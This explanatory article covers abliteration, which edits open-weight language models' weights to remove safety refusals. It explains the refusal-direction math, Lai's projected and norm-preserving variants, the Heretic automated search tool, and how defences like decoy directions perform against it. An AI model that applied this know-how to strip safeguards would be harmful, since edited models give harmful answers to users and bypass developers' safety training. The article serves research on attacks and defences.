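# Later Refinements of Abliteration: Projected and Norm-Preserving Variants and the Heretic Tool

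## The original method and the damage it can do

Abliteration edits a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that the model stops refusing requests, without any further training. People apply it to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Since 2025, developers have published refinements intended to do less harm to the model's other abilities. The main ones are Jim Lai's changes to the edit and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool Heretic, which searches for the edit automatically. Both modify a method from 2024.

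Developers first train a chat model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning is further training, either on example answers or on judgements about which of two answers is better. A developer loses control over the refusals once it publishes the model's weights, because they are stored in the same matrices as everything else the model has learned, and anyone who has the file can alter them. Until 2024, people usually did this by fine-tuning the model again, typically on examples of harmful answers. Abliteration requires no further training and no example answers.

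### The refusal direction and the plain edit

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each one. Each layer has two components that read from the stream and add their results back. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network, works on each token separately. Each component ends in a matrix that converts its internal result into a vector that can be added to the stream. The two matrices in each layer that write to the stream are the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection.

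Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that stream. They took 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ran them on harmful and harmless instructions, and recorded the activations (the values in the stream) just after the end of the instruction, where the model is about to start its answer. Averaging gives a harmful mean μ_harm and a harmless mean μ_safe. The refusal direction is the difference:

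r = μ_harm − μ_safe

and r̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate, so the team kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts, where a good candidate switched refusal off when they removed it, switched refusal on when they added it, and otherwise changed little.

When r̂ was removed from the residual stream, the models mostly stopped refusing a benchmark of 100 harmful instructions. When r was added, they refused harmless ones; one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A direction that merely accompanied refusal would not be expected to have both effects, so the two results together support the causal claim.

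To make the removal permanent, Arditi and colleagues changed every matrix W that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrix that sets the stream's starting value:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The term r̂ᵀW gives the component of W's output along r̂, and the edit subtracts that component. Multiplying the new matrix W′ on the left by r̂ᵀ gives r̂ᵀW − (r̂ᵀr̂)r̂ᵀW, which is zero because r̂ has length 1. The output of W′ therefore has no component along r̂ for any input. This edit, with no further changes to the direction or the matrix, is called difference-in-means ablation (DiM).

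The guarantee does not fully hold for some newer designs. Young (2026) compares removal methods on ten open-weight models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* and points out that the Gemma and OLMo models among them rescale each coordinate of a matrix's output before adding it to the stream. This rescaling can reintroduce a component along r̂, so the plain edit is incomplete in those models.

Even on the original models, the edit did not always produce a harmful answer. On a standard test of harmful requests, it succeeded 79.9% of the time on Llama-2 7B without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with the default one, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B's rates were similar without a system prompt (74.8%) and with the default one (79.2%). Arditi and colleagues could not fully explain the difference by the wording of the prompts.

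They also called their work an existence proof and said that their way of extracting the direction relied on heuristics and was probably not optimal. They left open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two later results. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, so the activations can still mark a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and got geometrically distinct vectors. Steering a model with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing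 harmless ones, but removing directions left other components of refusal in place, so one direction can control refusal very well without accounting for all of it.

### Signs of damage

At first the edit seemed to do little damage. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and apart from Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, the scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals. However, scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The drop was 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. The team noted that TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse, so a change in refusal could plausibly change the score without any loss of knowledge.

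In the same month, Labonne (2024) published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial that brought the method to hobbyists. He edited Daredevil-8B, a model made by merging relatives of Llama 3 8B, and its performance dropped on every benchmark he ran. He then trained the edited model on pairs of better and worse answers, which recovered most of the loss, but not on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. He thought the training data might have included too little maths.

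This result comes from one merged model and one choice of direction, so it shows that abliteration can do visible damage, but not how much it does in general. It also helped motivate later variants. Jim Lai's *Projected Abliteration* cites the drop when arguing that part of the refusal direction should stay in the model. Three features of the plain edit are suspected of causing the damage.

One source of damage is the overlap between r and the harmless mean. Even after μ_safe is subtracted from μ_harm, the resulting vector can still point partly along μ_safe, so it may not isolate what is special about harmful prompts. For example, if a stream had just two coordinates, with a harmless mean of (10, 2) and a harmful mean of (13, 6), then r would be (3, 4) and r̂ would be (0.6, 0.8). Along r̂, the harmful mean would measure 12.6 and the harmless mean 7.6. Reducing 12.6 to 7.6 would be enough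 to make harmful prompts look harmless, but the plain edit takes both values to zero, which moves ordinary prompts far from where the model normally has them.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, built a paper around this point. Zero, they argued, is not a meaningful default for an activation, since typical activations lie far from it. Their correction removes the component along r and then puts back the amount found in the harmless mean:

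v′ = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(μ_safe)

where v is an activation and proj_r its component along r. (If r happened to be perpendicular to the harmless mean, the last term would vanish and the plain removal would already be correct.) On an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network and not a transformer, plain removal produced strings of junk characters, while the corrected version produced coherent text. That is a dramatic failure, but Marshall and colleagues did not see it in Llama 2, where plain removal was a much gentler intervention. The RWKV case establishes that the offset can wreck a model. How much it costs an ordinary transformer is a separate matter.

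The direction r may also contain signals unrelated to refusal. In *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, Cristofano (2026) writes r as a true refusal signal plus a weighted sum of directions for maths, coding, style and other features that happen to correlate with harmful prompts. If this is right, deleting r also deletes part of each of those directions. That would fit Labonne's persistently low maths score, although he did not test for it.

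A second suspicion is that the edit does harm by changing the lengths of the rows of W. Each row produces one coordinate of what the matrix adds to the stream. The edit subtracts the same vector, r̂ᵀW, from every row, scaled by that row's entry in r̂, so rows with a large entry change most. Some rows can get longer and others shorter, but the sum of their squared lengths always falls by the squared length of r̂ᵀW. Young lists this as a weakness because it shifts the scale of the activations, and later layers learned to work with the original scale. The argument is plausible, but some of the shortening is an unavoidable result of removing a component from the matrix. Only an experiment can show whether the change in length does harm of its own.

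Someone also has to choose by hand which layer's direction to use and how strongly to remove it. The factor λ sets the strength in W′ = W − λr̂r̂ᵀW, where λ = 1 gives the full removal above. Arditi and colleagues scored their candidate directions and penalised those that changed the model's behaviour on other prompts. Labonne instead had the model answer four test instructions under each of 20 candidate directions, screened out stock refusals and picked a winner by reading the rest. This procedure doesn't check for lost ability, so the performance drop he found could reflect an unlucky pick as easily as a flaw in the formula. Heretic automates these choices, so a comparison between Heretic and a hand-made edit changes at least two things at once.

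### How people measure refusal and damage

Testing any of these suspicions requires measuring how much the model still refuses and how much it has otherwise changed.

The easiest way to measure refusals is a keyword count. A program searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and calls the answer a refusal if it finds one. It therefore misses polite evasions in unusual words and counts gibberish as a non-refusal. It can also count a full answer as a refusal because a disclaimer at the end contains a stock phrase. The results depend heavily on how much text the program reads. Across 42 edited models, Young found that keyword counts over the first 100 tokens matched a stronger measure on average, though they were off by 7.0 percentage points in either direction for a typical model. Over answers of up to 512 tokens, they were on average 8.4 points higher than that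 measure.

The stronger measure is a judge model, a second language model that reads the answer and labels it. Young used one called WildGuard and defined residual refusal as the share of harmful test prompts whose answers WildGuard labels as refusals. Judge models handle paraphrase better than keyword matching does. In an earlier study that Young cites, WildGuard's agreement with human labels was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.37 for keyword matching. But nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on the output of edited models, which may differ from anything in its training data.

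A low refusal rate also doesn't show what the model did instead of refusing. Of the answers from Young's larger edited models that WildGuard did not count as refusals, WildGuard rated only 55.8% harmful, while another classifier rated 75.1% harmful. The rest could be evasive, useless or cut off at the length limit. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defences against abliteration, describes how judges that score harm rate a model as safe when it is too broken to produce anything harmful. To catch this problem, Young checked separately for empty or repetitive text and found that such text was rare.

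The quickest measure of damage is first-token KL divergence. It compares the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to every token that could open an answer, and it is zero when they are identical. Averaged over harmless prompts, it estimates how much the edit has disturbed ordinary behaviour. But it covers only the first token, and an edited model can open a maths answer exactly as before and go wrong in the fourth line. Young's data showed almost no correlation (−0.03) between this measure and the change in benchmark scores.

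Teacher-forced divergence looks at whole answers. The tester takes the original model's answer y to a harmless prompt, feeds it to both models token by token, and records how much less probable the edited model finds each one:

average over tokens of log p_orig(y) − log p_mod(y)

A divergence of 0.1 means that the edited model gives the original's tokens about 90% of their former probability, on (geometric) average. Here the correlation between divergence and the change in benchmark scores was −0.48, so larger divergence tended to go with larger losses. But divergence also rises when the edited model changes in harmless ways, such as preferring an equally good phrasing or dropping a needless warning. The average can also be low when a few answers are badly damaged but most are untouched.

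Capability benchmarks measure what most users care about, such as whether the model can still do maths, write code, follow instructions and recall facts, but they can miss damage to abilities they don't test. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a blog post on an edited Qwen3.5-27B, reports a loss of 0.66 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and losses of 5.75 and 6.87 points on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. The MMLU result alone would make the edit look harmless. The TruthfulQA losses are hard to interpret because, as Arditi and colleagues pointed out, its questions are close to the kind that models refuse.

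Benchmark software can fail too. In Young's study, the standard program for scoring one coding test cut the first word off every solution and gave every model a zero until Young patched it. Even working benchmarks give noisy scores. The standard error of a single score in that study ranged from 0.7 to 3.9 points, depending on the test, so a gap of one or two points between two edits of the same model may be due to chance.

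## Jim Lai's changes to the direction and to the edit

Jim Lai publishes edited models under the name grimjim on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models. In two posts there in October and November 2025, he proposed fixes for two of the suspected causes of damage: the overlap between the refusal direction and the harmless mean, and the change in row lengths. He worked mainly on Google's Gemma 3 12B Instruct.

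### Projecting out the harmless mean

Any refusal direction r splits into a part that lies along the harmless mean and a part perpendicular to it. In the October post, *Projected Abliteration*, Lai keeps only the perpendicular part. If μ̂ is the harmless mean scaled to length 1, the new direction is

r_proj = r − (r·μ̂)μ̂

The term r·μ̂ measures how far r points along the harmless mean, and the formula subtracts that component from r. The edit then proceeds as before, with r_proj (scaled to length 1) in place of r. The extra computation is trivial because computing r already requires both means.

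Suppose the stream had two coordinates, with a harmless mean of (4, 0) and a harmful mean of (3, 2). Then r is (−1, 2), μ̂ is (1, 0) and r·μ̂ is −1, so r_proj is (0, 2). Removing r from the stream would move both means to (3.2, 1.6), making harmful and harmless prompts the same on average but also shifting the harmless mean. Removing r_proj instead leaves the harmless mean at (4, 0) and moves the harmful mean to (3, 0), which is close to the harmless mean but not equal to it.

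Removing r_proj leaves the harmless mean unchanged in any number of dimensions, because the two are perpendicular. Marshall and colleagues' correction also leaves the harmless mean unchanged, and in this example it would move the harmful mean all the way to (4, 0). But it has to add a constant back after the removal, whereas Lai's version only changes the direction used in the weight edit.

Neither method protects individual harmless prompts, whose activations scatter around the mean and still lose their component along the removed direction. The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. Young cites an experiment by Petrov in which harmless prompts matched by topic to the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction.

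Lai gave a theoretical reason for leaving the parallel part in the model. In Gemma 3 12B, r pointed partly towards the harmful mean and partly away from the harmless mean. He concluded that refusal combines a push towards refusing with a separate push away from complying, and that there is no theoretical reason for an edit meant to produce compliance to remove the second push. The evidence for this is weak. When two different vectors have the same length, subtracting one from the other always gives a vector that points partly away from the one subtracted and partly towards the other. Two means of similar length would therefore give Lai's pattern whatever refusal consists of. He also admits that the meaning of the parallel part is unclear, and that it could be an incidental difference between contexts, something refusal needs, or sampling noise.

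Weidmann, who was building Heretic at the time, disputed the theory in the comments. He argued that instruction training pairs harmless prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. In his view, it includes no unhelpful answers other than refusals, so nothing in it would lead a model to represent refusing and not complying as two different things. He also thought that Lai had the logic backwards, because if part of r pushes away from compliance, removing that part ought to make the model comply more.

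Lai replied that fine-tuning has already optimised the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and that subtracting a push away from the harmless direction shifts them from that position. His intuition was "if it ain't broke, don't fix it", and he speculated that the shift might cause "overcompliance" or hallucination.

The two-coordinate example partly supports both Weidmann and Lai. Removing r closes the gap between harmful and harmless prompts completely, while projection leaves a gap of 1, as Weidmann's objection suggests. But removing r also moves the harmless mean by about 1.8, which is Lai's concern. Lai doesn't answer the point about training in his reply. The practical case for projection doesn't depend on the theory, though, because it only requires that moving the harmless mean does damage.

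Weidmann had also tried an essentially equivalent change in his own tool, Heretic, which scores each candidate edit on refusals and on KL divergence over harmless prompts. The search converged on slightly worse scores with projection than without it. He gave no figures and added that the idea could still be right in general. The test is also weak evidence about lost ability, because first-token KL divergence measures it poorly. Heretic later adopted projection anyway, as part of its MPOA method.

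Lai reported that his edited Gemma answered harmful test prompts but still added disclaimers and safety warnings. He took this to confirm the finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. The behaviour fits that finding, but a model could also add warnings as a learned pattern, and Lai reports no measurement of whether the activations still marked the requests as harmful. The finding also does not settle his dispute with Weidmann, which is about the difference between refusing and not complying.

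### Extreme activations in Gemma 3

Besides adding projection, Lai clipped the most extreme values in each activation before averaging. He did this because some of Gemma 3 12B's activations were far larger than the rest, which he attributed to the activation function in its MLPs. These outliers made the harmful and harmless means look almost parallel and hid the difference between them. Without clipping, plain abliteration made the model's output ungrammatical. Mistral's Nemo 12B, a model of similar size, needed no clipping.

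An exaggerated example shows how outliers could do this. Let the harmless mean be (1000, 3) and the harmful mean (990, 7), where the first coordinate is the outlier. The difference r is (−10, 4), which points mostly along the outlier even though the two means differ by only 1% in that coordinate. Removing r from the stream would move the harmless mean from (1000, 3) to about (139, 347), and a model might well stop producing grammatical text after such a large shift.

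Clipping would fix this by capping the first coordinate before it could dominate r. Projection would also fix it, because the harmless mean in this example lies almost entirely along the outlier coordinate. Removing the part of r along the harmless mean leaves about (−0.01, 4.03), where the first coordinate is close to zero. In a model with a few dominant coordinates, the two remedies therefore overlap, and either might be enough.

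Lai's October results don't separate the effects of projection and clipping. He reports that the plain edit without clipping failed and that the projected edit with clipping worked, but he gives no result for either change alone. Young's study doesn't separate them either, because Young left clipping off in every run, including those on Gemma 2 and Gemma 4.

Weidmann praised the clipping and said he intended to copy it. He had also found Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4 and GPT-OSS harder to abliterate than earlier models, but he explained this differently. He suspected that newer models are "denser", meaning that they pack more into the same weights, so a crude edit does more damage for the same reduction in refusals. As evidence, he noted that storing weights at low precision also degrades these models more than older ones. Outliers and density could both contribute, and neither Lai nor Weidmann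 tested one explanation against the other.

### Applying a direction at another layer

Lai measured the refusal direction at a few layers and applied each direction to a stretch of neighbouring layers, since editing too few layers left refusals in place. This creates a problem for projection. The harmless mean changes from layer to layer, so a direction perpendicular to it at the layer where Lai measured may not be perpendicular to it at the other layers he edited.

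His answer was to make the same correction again at the destination. If μ̂_k is the normalised harmless mean at the layer k that receives the edit, the direction for that layer becomes

r_k = r_proj − (r_proj·μ̂_k)μ̂_k

Lai calls this biprojected abliteration. He says in his November post, *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* (2025), that some refusals came back when he used it, but he doesn't say how many.

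Lai later attributed their return to self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) had found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, other layers restored about 70% of the original computation. Lai's explanation was that the layers he had left alone or edited less effectively rebuilt some of the refusal signal. He concluded that the edit has to cover many layers at once, and that changing the number of edited layers gives crude control over how much refusal survives.

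That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that biprojection removes less of the original direction than projection does, so more of the refusal signal may have survived without any repair. Lai's projected edit had already covered many layers, and self-repair should have affected it too. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to measure how later layers respond to each edit, and Lai does not report doing so. Young also mentions self-repair as a possible reason some newer models resist abliteration, but did not measure it either.

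Weidmann also questioned this reasoning, asking why refusal would mean the same thing throughout the stream when harmlessness is specific to each layer. Another commenter suggested that refusal works like a flag that one layer sets and later layers keep reading, while the useful processing of a harmless prompt changes at every layer. Lai replied that he had found that giving each layer its own refusal direction worked less well than applying a few good ones across layers, and he thought something deeper was going on that he could not yet characterise.

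### Keeping the row lengths

The November post's main proposal concerns the edit itself. Lai objected that the plain edit mixes up two things, the direction in which each row of W points and the row's length. His concern, like Young's later one, was the shift in the scale of the activations. He thought the scale especially important in Gemma 3, where the outliers probably carry information that the model needs. (Clipping affects only the measurement of the refusal direction and does not remove outliers from the model.)

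The norm-preserving edit therefore splits each row wᵢ into its length mᵢ and a row ŵᵢ of length 1. It removes the refusal direction from the matrix of unit rows, Ŵ, and then stretches or shrinks each result back to the original length:

wᵢ,new = mᵢ · (ŵᵢ − r̂ᵢp) / ‖ŵᵢ − r̂ᵢp‖, with p = r̂ᵀŴ

Here r̂ᵢ is the i-th entry of r̂, and the double bars stand for length. Every row keeps its original length.

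However, restoring the lengths can bring back part of what the edit removed. For example, if a matrix has rows (3, 4) and (0, 2) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the matrix's component along r̂ is 0.6 times the first row plus 0.8 times the second, or (1.8, 4.0), which has length 4.39. The plain edit changes the rows to (1.92, 1.6) and (−1.44, −1.2). These cancel when weighted by 0.6 and 0.8, so nothing remains along r̂.

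The norm-preserving edit gives rows of about (4.98, 0.42) and (−1.99, −0.17), which have their original lengths of 5 and 2. But it stretches the two rows by different amounts, so they no longer cancel. Their weighted sum is about (1.40, 0.12), with length 1.40, which is 32% of the original 4.39.

The 32% figure applies only to this toy matrix. Real matrices have thousands of rows, so each entry of r̂ is usually small and the subtraction barely changes any one row's length. The share that remains then depends mainly on how unequal the original row lengths were, and if they were all the same, almost nothing would remain. Lai does not report the figure for Gemma. Young guarded against the problem in a variant of MPOA for models that rescale a matrix's output before adding it to the stream, by restricting the step that restores row lengths to changes that add nothing along the refusal direction.

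Restoring the row norms also weakens the guarantee that projection gave. Subtracting r_proj from W leaves the harmless mean unchanged, but rescaling each row by its own factor generally shifts it. The plain edit is also the smallest change to W (by the sum of squared differences) that removes the direction completely. In the toy example, it changes the matrix by 4.39, compared with 5.04 for the norm-preserving edit. Lai's method therefore changes the weights more to keep their scale, which is worthwhile only if changes of scale do more harm than the additional change to the weights.

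The subtraction is a rank-1 modification, meaning a change that one column and one row of numbers can specify. Lai describes the result of the whole edit this way too, but restoring the lengths multiplies each row by a different factor, so the whole edit is not rank-1. This matters for Heretic's MPOA, which stores its edits in a compact low-rank form and, as Young notes, restores the lengths only approximately.

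### The leaderboard scores

Lai supported the new method with scores from the UGI Leaderboard, a public ranking whose initials stand for "uncensored general intelligence". He used the UGI score to gauge how well an edit had removed refusals and NatInt, another score on the leaderboard, to gauge reasoning. *Norm-Preserving Biprojected Abliteration* gives these results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Version | UGI | NatInt |
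|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.58 | 18.72 |
| Standard abliteration | 32.08 | 18.64 |
| Norm-preserving, biprojected | 32.61 | 21.33 |

The two edited models score almost the same on UGI. On NatInt, standard abliteration lost only 0.08 points, so a better method had hardly any damage to prevent. The case for the new method depends instead on its gain of 2.61 points over the original model. Lai gives no error bars or repeated runs, and with a single model it is hard to know whether the gain would recur.

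The post also doesn't identify the standard abliterated model or describe how its maker chose the layers and treated the outliers. Lai's new model combined clipping, biprojection and norm preservation, so even a reliable difference between the two models would not show which change produced it. In January 2026, Lai wrote in the comments that he should have taken better notes on the final Gemma edit, and his recollection of the layers he had measured differed from the post.

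Someone had evidently abliterated Gemma 3 12B in the standard way and got a model that scored about as well as the original, so projection does not seem essential to avoiding the ungrammatical output that Lai had seen. If that person clipped the outliers, clipping was enough to keep the model coherent without projection. If not, even clipping was unnecessary, at least for that choice of layers and strength.

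Lai suggested that removing the refusals may have restored ability that safety training had suppressed. He calls this loss the "safety tax", a term from Huang and colleagues (2025) for the reduction in reasoning ability that safety training can cause. His hypothesis is reasonable but, as he says, needs more investigation. Standard abliteration raised the UGI score nearly as much but produced no gain on NatInt. If the safety tax explains both results, the standard edit must have recovered a similar amount of ability and then lost almost exactly that amount through damage. This is possible, but the gain from the new edit could also be a lucky score or a benefit unrelated to safety training.

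## Heretic: searching for the edit automatically

Lai chose the layers for his Gemma edit by hand. Weidmann's tool Heretic automates such choices with a search program that tries many edits and scores each one. Weidmann publishes the tool on GitHub under the name p-e-w and explains the method in his documentation for *Heretic* (2025).

### The search loop

Heretic first computes a refusal direction at every layer, as the plain edit does. An optimiser then proposes parameters for an edit, and Heretic applies that edit to the weights. Heretic counts how many harmful prompts the edited model refuses, by looking for stock refusal phrases, and measures first-token KL divergence on harmless prompts. The optimiser uses both scores to propose the next edit, and the cycle repeats.

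The optimiser is a tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) from the software library Optuna. It sorts the edits tried so far into a better group and the rest. For each setting, it estimates two densities, g(x) for how common the value x is in the better group and b(x) for how common it is in the rest, and proposes values for which g(x)/b(x) is large. If strong edits to the MLP matrices are mostly in the worse group, for example, later proposals will tend to use weaker ones. "Tree-structured" means that some settings exist only when another has a certain value. In Heretic, the search chooses which layer's direction to use only if it has chosen a single direction for the whole model.

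A TPE needs only the scores. This suits the problem because a refusal count changes in whole steps, so it provides no gradient for adjusting the weights.

With two scores to minimise, refusals and divergence, there is usually no single best edit. For example, one edit might leave 3 refusals at a divergence of 0.16 and another 10 refusals at 0.05, so neither is better on both scores. A third edit with 10 refusals at 0.20 is worse than the first on both, so it can be discarded. The edits left after discarding all such edits form a Pareto front, and someone still has to decide how much divergence to accept for one fewer refusal.

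Researchers have made that decision differently. Young chose the edit with the fewest refusals under a fixed cap on divergence. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, a paper on defending models against abliteration, chose whichever of 200 trials produced the most harmful answers. Two published results for "Heretic" on the same model could therefore differ because the researchers chose edits from different ends of the front.

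### What the search can change

Heretic lets the strength of the removal, λ, vary from layer to layer, so that the edit at layer j is

W′ = W − λ_j r̂r̂ᵀW

Multiplying by r̂ᵀ shows that the output's component along r̂ shrinks to (1 − λ_j) times its original size. Heretic searches over four numbers that describe the whole profile of strengths λ_j: the peak strength, the position of the peak, a lower strength, and the distance over which the profile falls from one to the other. Choosing each λ_j separately in a model with 40 layers and two edited matrices per layer would mean searching over 80 strengths, which would take far more trials.

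Heretic uses separate profiles for the attention and MLP matrices. Weidmann found that editing the MLP matrices tends to damage a model more than editing the attention matrices, though he gives no figures. Separate profiles let the search edit the MLP matrices more lightly.

The direction can vary too. Either each layer uses its own refusal direction, or all layers share one. A shared direction may lie between those of two neighbouring layers k and k + 1:

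r = (1 − t)r_k + t·r_{k+1}, with t between 0 and 1

Weidmann writes that this unlocks "a vast space of additional directions", though in one sense the space is quite small. Mixtures of neighbouring directions all lie on a single bent line through a space with thousands of dimensions, and each is still a blend of two differences in means. If both neighbours carry some of the maths or coding signal that Cristofano suspects, their blend will normally carry it too.

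Each edit is defined by nine numbers, one for the direction and four for each of the two kinds of matrix. Trying every combination of just ten values for each number would take a billion edits, so Heretic uses an optimiser instead.

Unlike the original edit, Heretic does not guarantee that the refusal direction is completely removed, because it leaves the embedding matrix unchanged and often removes the direction only partly from the matrices it edits. This is sensible given the search's goals, since further removal only adds divergence once the model has stopped refusing.

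### The published comparison

Weidmann compares his edit of Gemma 3 12B with two edits that people made by hand:

| Version | Refusals out of 100 harmful prompts | First-token KL divergence on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Labonne's second edit | 3 | 1.04 |
| Edit by huihui-ai | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic | 3 | 0.16 |

The divergences are easier to read with the definition in view. If p(t) is the original model's probability for a first token t and q(t) the edited model's, the usual form is

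D = Σ p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

Read this way, a value of 0.16 means that the edited model gives the original model's first tokens, on geometric average, about 85% of the probability the original gave them. The figure is 64% for a value of 0.45 and 35% for 1.04.

Heretic got the same refusal count while disturbing the first token much less, which Weidmann takes as a sign of less damage to the model's capabilities. But refusals and first-token divergence are the two quantities that Heretic minimises, and the other two makers may have been aiming at something else, such as answers that read well. The table is good evidence that the search does what Weidmann built it to do, but much weaker evidence about maths or coding ability, which first-token divergence tracks poorly.

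The scores also come from Heretic's own evaluation, and Weidmann doesn't report retesting on prompts that weren't used in the search. Picking the best of many trials on a limited set of prompts tends to overstate how well that trial performs. Even without that effect, 3 refusals in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8%, so the three edits may not be as evenly matched as they look.

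Weidmann says in the documentation that Labonne's second edit already varied the strength across layers, yet that edit has the highest divergence of the three. Varying the strength is evidently not enough by itself to produce the improvement, and Heretic adds a systematic way of choosing how the strength varies. The table provides no evidence about Lai's refinements, because Weidmann doesn't state which version of the tool produced his model.

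He warns readers that metrics "never tell the whole story" and quotes users who liked the results. By version 1.3, Heretic could also run standard benchmarks on a finished model, but the search does not use their scores.

### From the first release to version 2.0

Weidmann started the GitHub repository in about September 2025, judging by its age in May 2026 on SourcePulse's statistics page, *heretic by p-e-w*. For the first packaged release, which he later withdrew as broken, he credited only Arditi and colleagues for the underlying method. By March 2026 he was also crediting Lai's two posts.

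Heretic version 1.2 added MPOA, its combination of projection and norm preservation. Weidmann had tried projection earlier, with disappointing results, before Lai published the norm-preserving part.

Version 2.0 made a different method, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), the default. ARA does not use a refusal direction. For each matrix it targets, it fits an update meant to keep outputs on harmless prompts unchanged and move outputs on harmful prompts towards the harmless ones. Unlike a plain edit, which can only delete one direction, an ARA update can change the output along many directions at once, so it can in principle affect any refusal mechanism that shows up in the outputs of those matrices.

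Lai's projection protects only the average harmless activation, while ARA is designed to keep outputs steady on all of its harmless examples. How well this protects ordinary use depends on how well the examples represent it, and Young warns that the fit may be too specific to the prompts. ARA is also closer to training than earlier methods because it fits weights to target outputs, but it fits one matrix at a time rather than training the whole model.

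Weidmann justifies ARA by arguing that directional methods increasingly fail on new models. He writes that standard abliteration works easily on older models, but calls directional ablation "woefully inadequate" for the latest generation. In October 2025 he had made the weaker claim that newer models were "denser" and harder to edit. Young describes Weidmann's evidence as a result on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in a pull request, the note a programmer attaches to a proposed code change. Young's study is the first independent test of the claim across model generations.

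Even if the claim is right, the cause could be something other than refusal spreading over more directions, such as a new architecture or self-repair in later layers. Young cites one case against the spreading explanation, in which a 7-billion-parameter model went through adversarial safety training and its refusal still occupied only a few dimensions but had moved to an earlier layer.

### How widely people use it

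In *Heretic 1.2 released*, Weidmann counted more than 1,300 published models made with Heretic in the three months since its first release. He put this at more than a third of all abliterated models ever published. The March 2026 documentation gave a more cautious figure of "well over 1,000", and a May 2026 copy of the version 1.3 documentation gave "well over 3000". The repository had 21,748 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) that month.

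These are the developer's own counts of uploads. The 1,300 includes compressed copies of the same model, and none of the figures measures how many people run the resulting models. Still, from these counts, Heretic appears to have quickly become the usual way to make an abliterated model. The field was already active before Heretic. Muhamed and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found over 8,600 openly available models with altered safety behaviour, including ones made by other methods, and tens of millions of downloads.

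### What automation changes for defenders

The first change is that more people can make an edit. Labonne's 2024 procedure required someone to compare candidate directions by reading the model's answers. Weidmann writes that Heretic requires no understanding of transformers and that "anyone who knows how to run a command-line program" can use it. A run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 45 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Even before Heretic, people who only wanted an uncensored model needed little skill, because they could download one that someone else had edited. Automation matters more for how soon an edited copy appears after a model's release and for how many models get one.

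It also raises the standard that a defence has to meet. Before Heretic existed, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues tested a defence in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025). They fine-tuned models to give longer refusals, with an overview of the topic and an ethical reason around the refusal, so that the signal would be less uniform. After simple abliteration, three such models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful prompts. That is an impressive result against an untuned attack, but later work has shown that such a result can be a very poor guide to how a defence performs against a tuned one.

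Muhamed and colleagues attacked several defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. One was simple ablation of the refusal direction while the model runs, and the other was Heretic, for which they report the most successful of 200 trials. The figures are the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer:

| Defence | Simple ablation | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 |
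| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| Decoy directions | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 |

ReFAT and LAT interfere with the model's activations while training it to behave safely, and ReFAT targets the refusal direction in particular. Both appear to work very well against simple ablation but give almost no protection against Heretic. The two columns differ in more than tuning, because the simple attack changes activations and Heretic changes weights.

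*INSEP* offers a closer comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, with both attacks editing weights and the plain edit using its best layer. A classifier scored the harm in the answers from 0 to 1. On the undefended model, the plain edit scored 0.80 and Heretic 0.85, so the search added little. On a model with a defence called ART, the plain edit scored 0.16 and Heretic 0.60. Heretic scored higher than the plain edit on all seven defended models. The search seems to help most when a defence has already stopped the plain edit.

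The decoy directions in the table are Muhamed and colleagues' own defence. It rewires a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model so that they respond when an activation has a large component along the refusal direction. The neurons then write a strong signal along a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction. Harmful prompts activate these neurons much more than harmless ones do, so the difference in means points mostly along the decoy, and an attacker who removes it leaves most of the real refusal mechanism in place. If the two means differ by 2 along the refusal direction and by 20 along the decoy, the estimated direction has an overlap of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, where 1 means identical.

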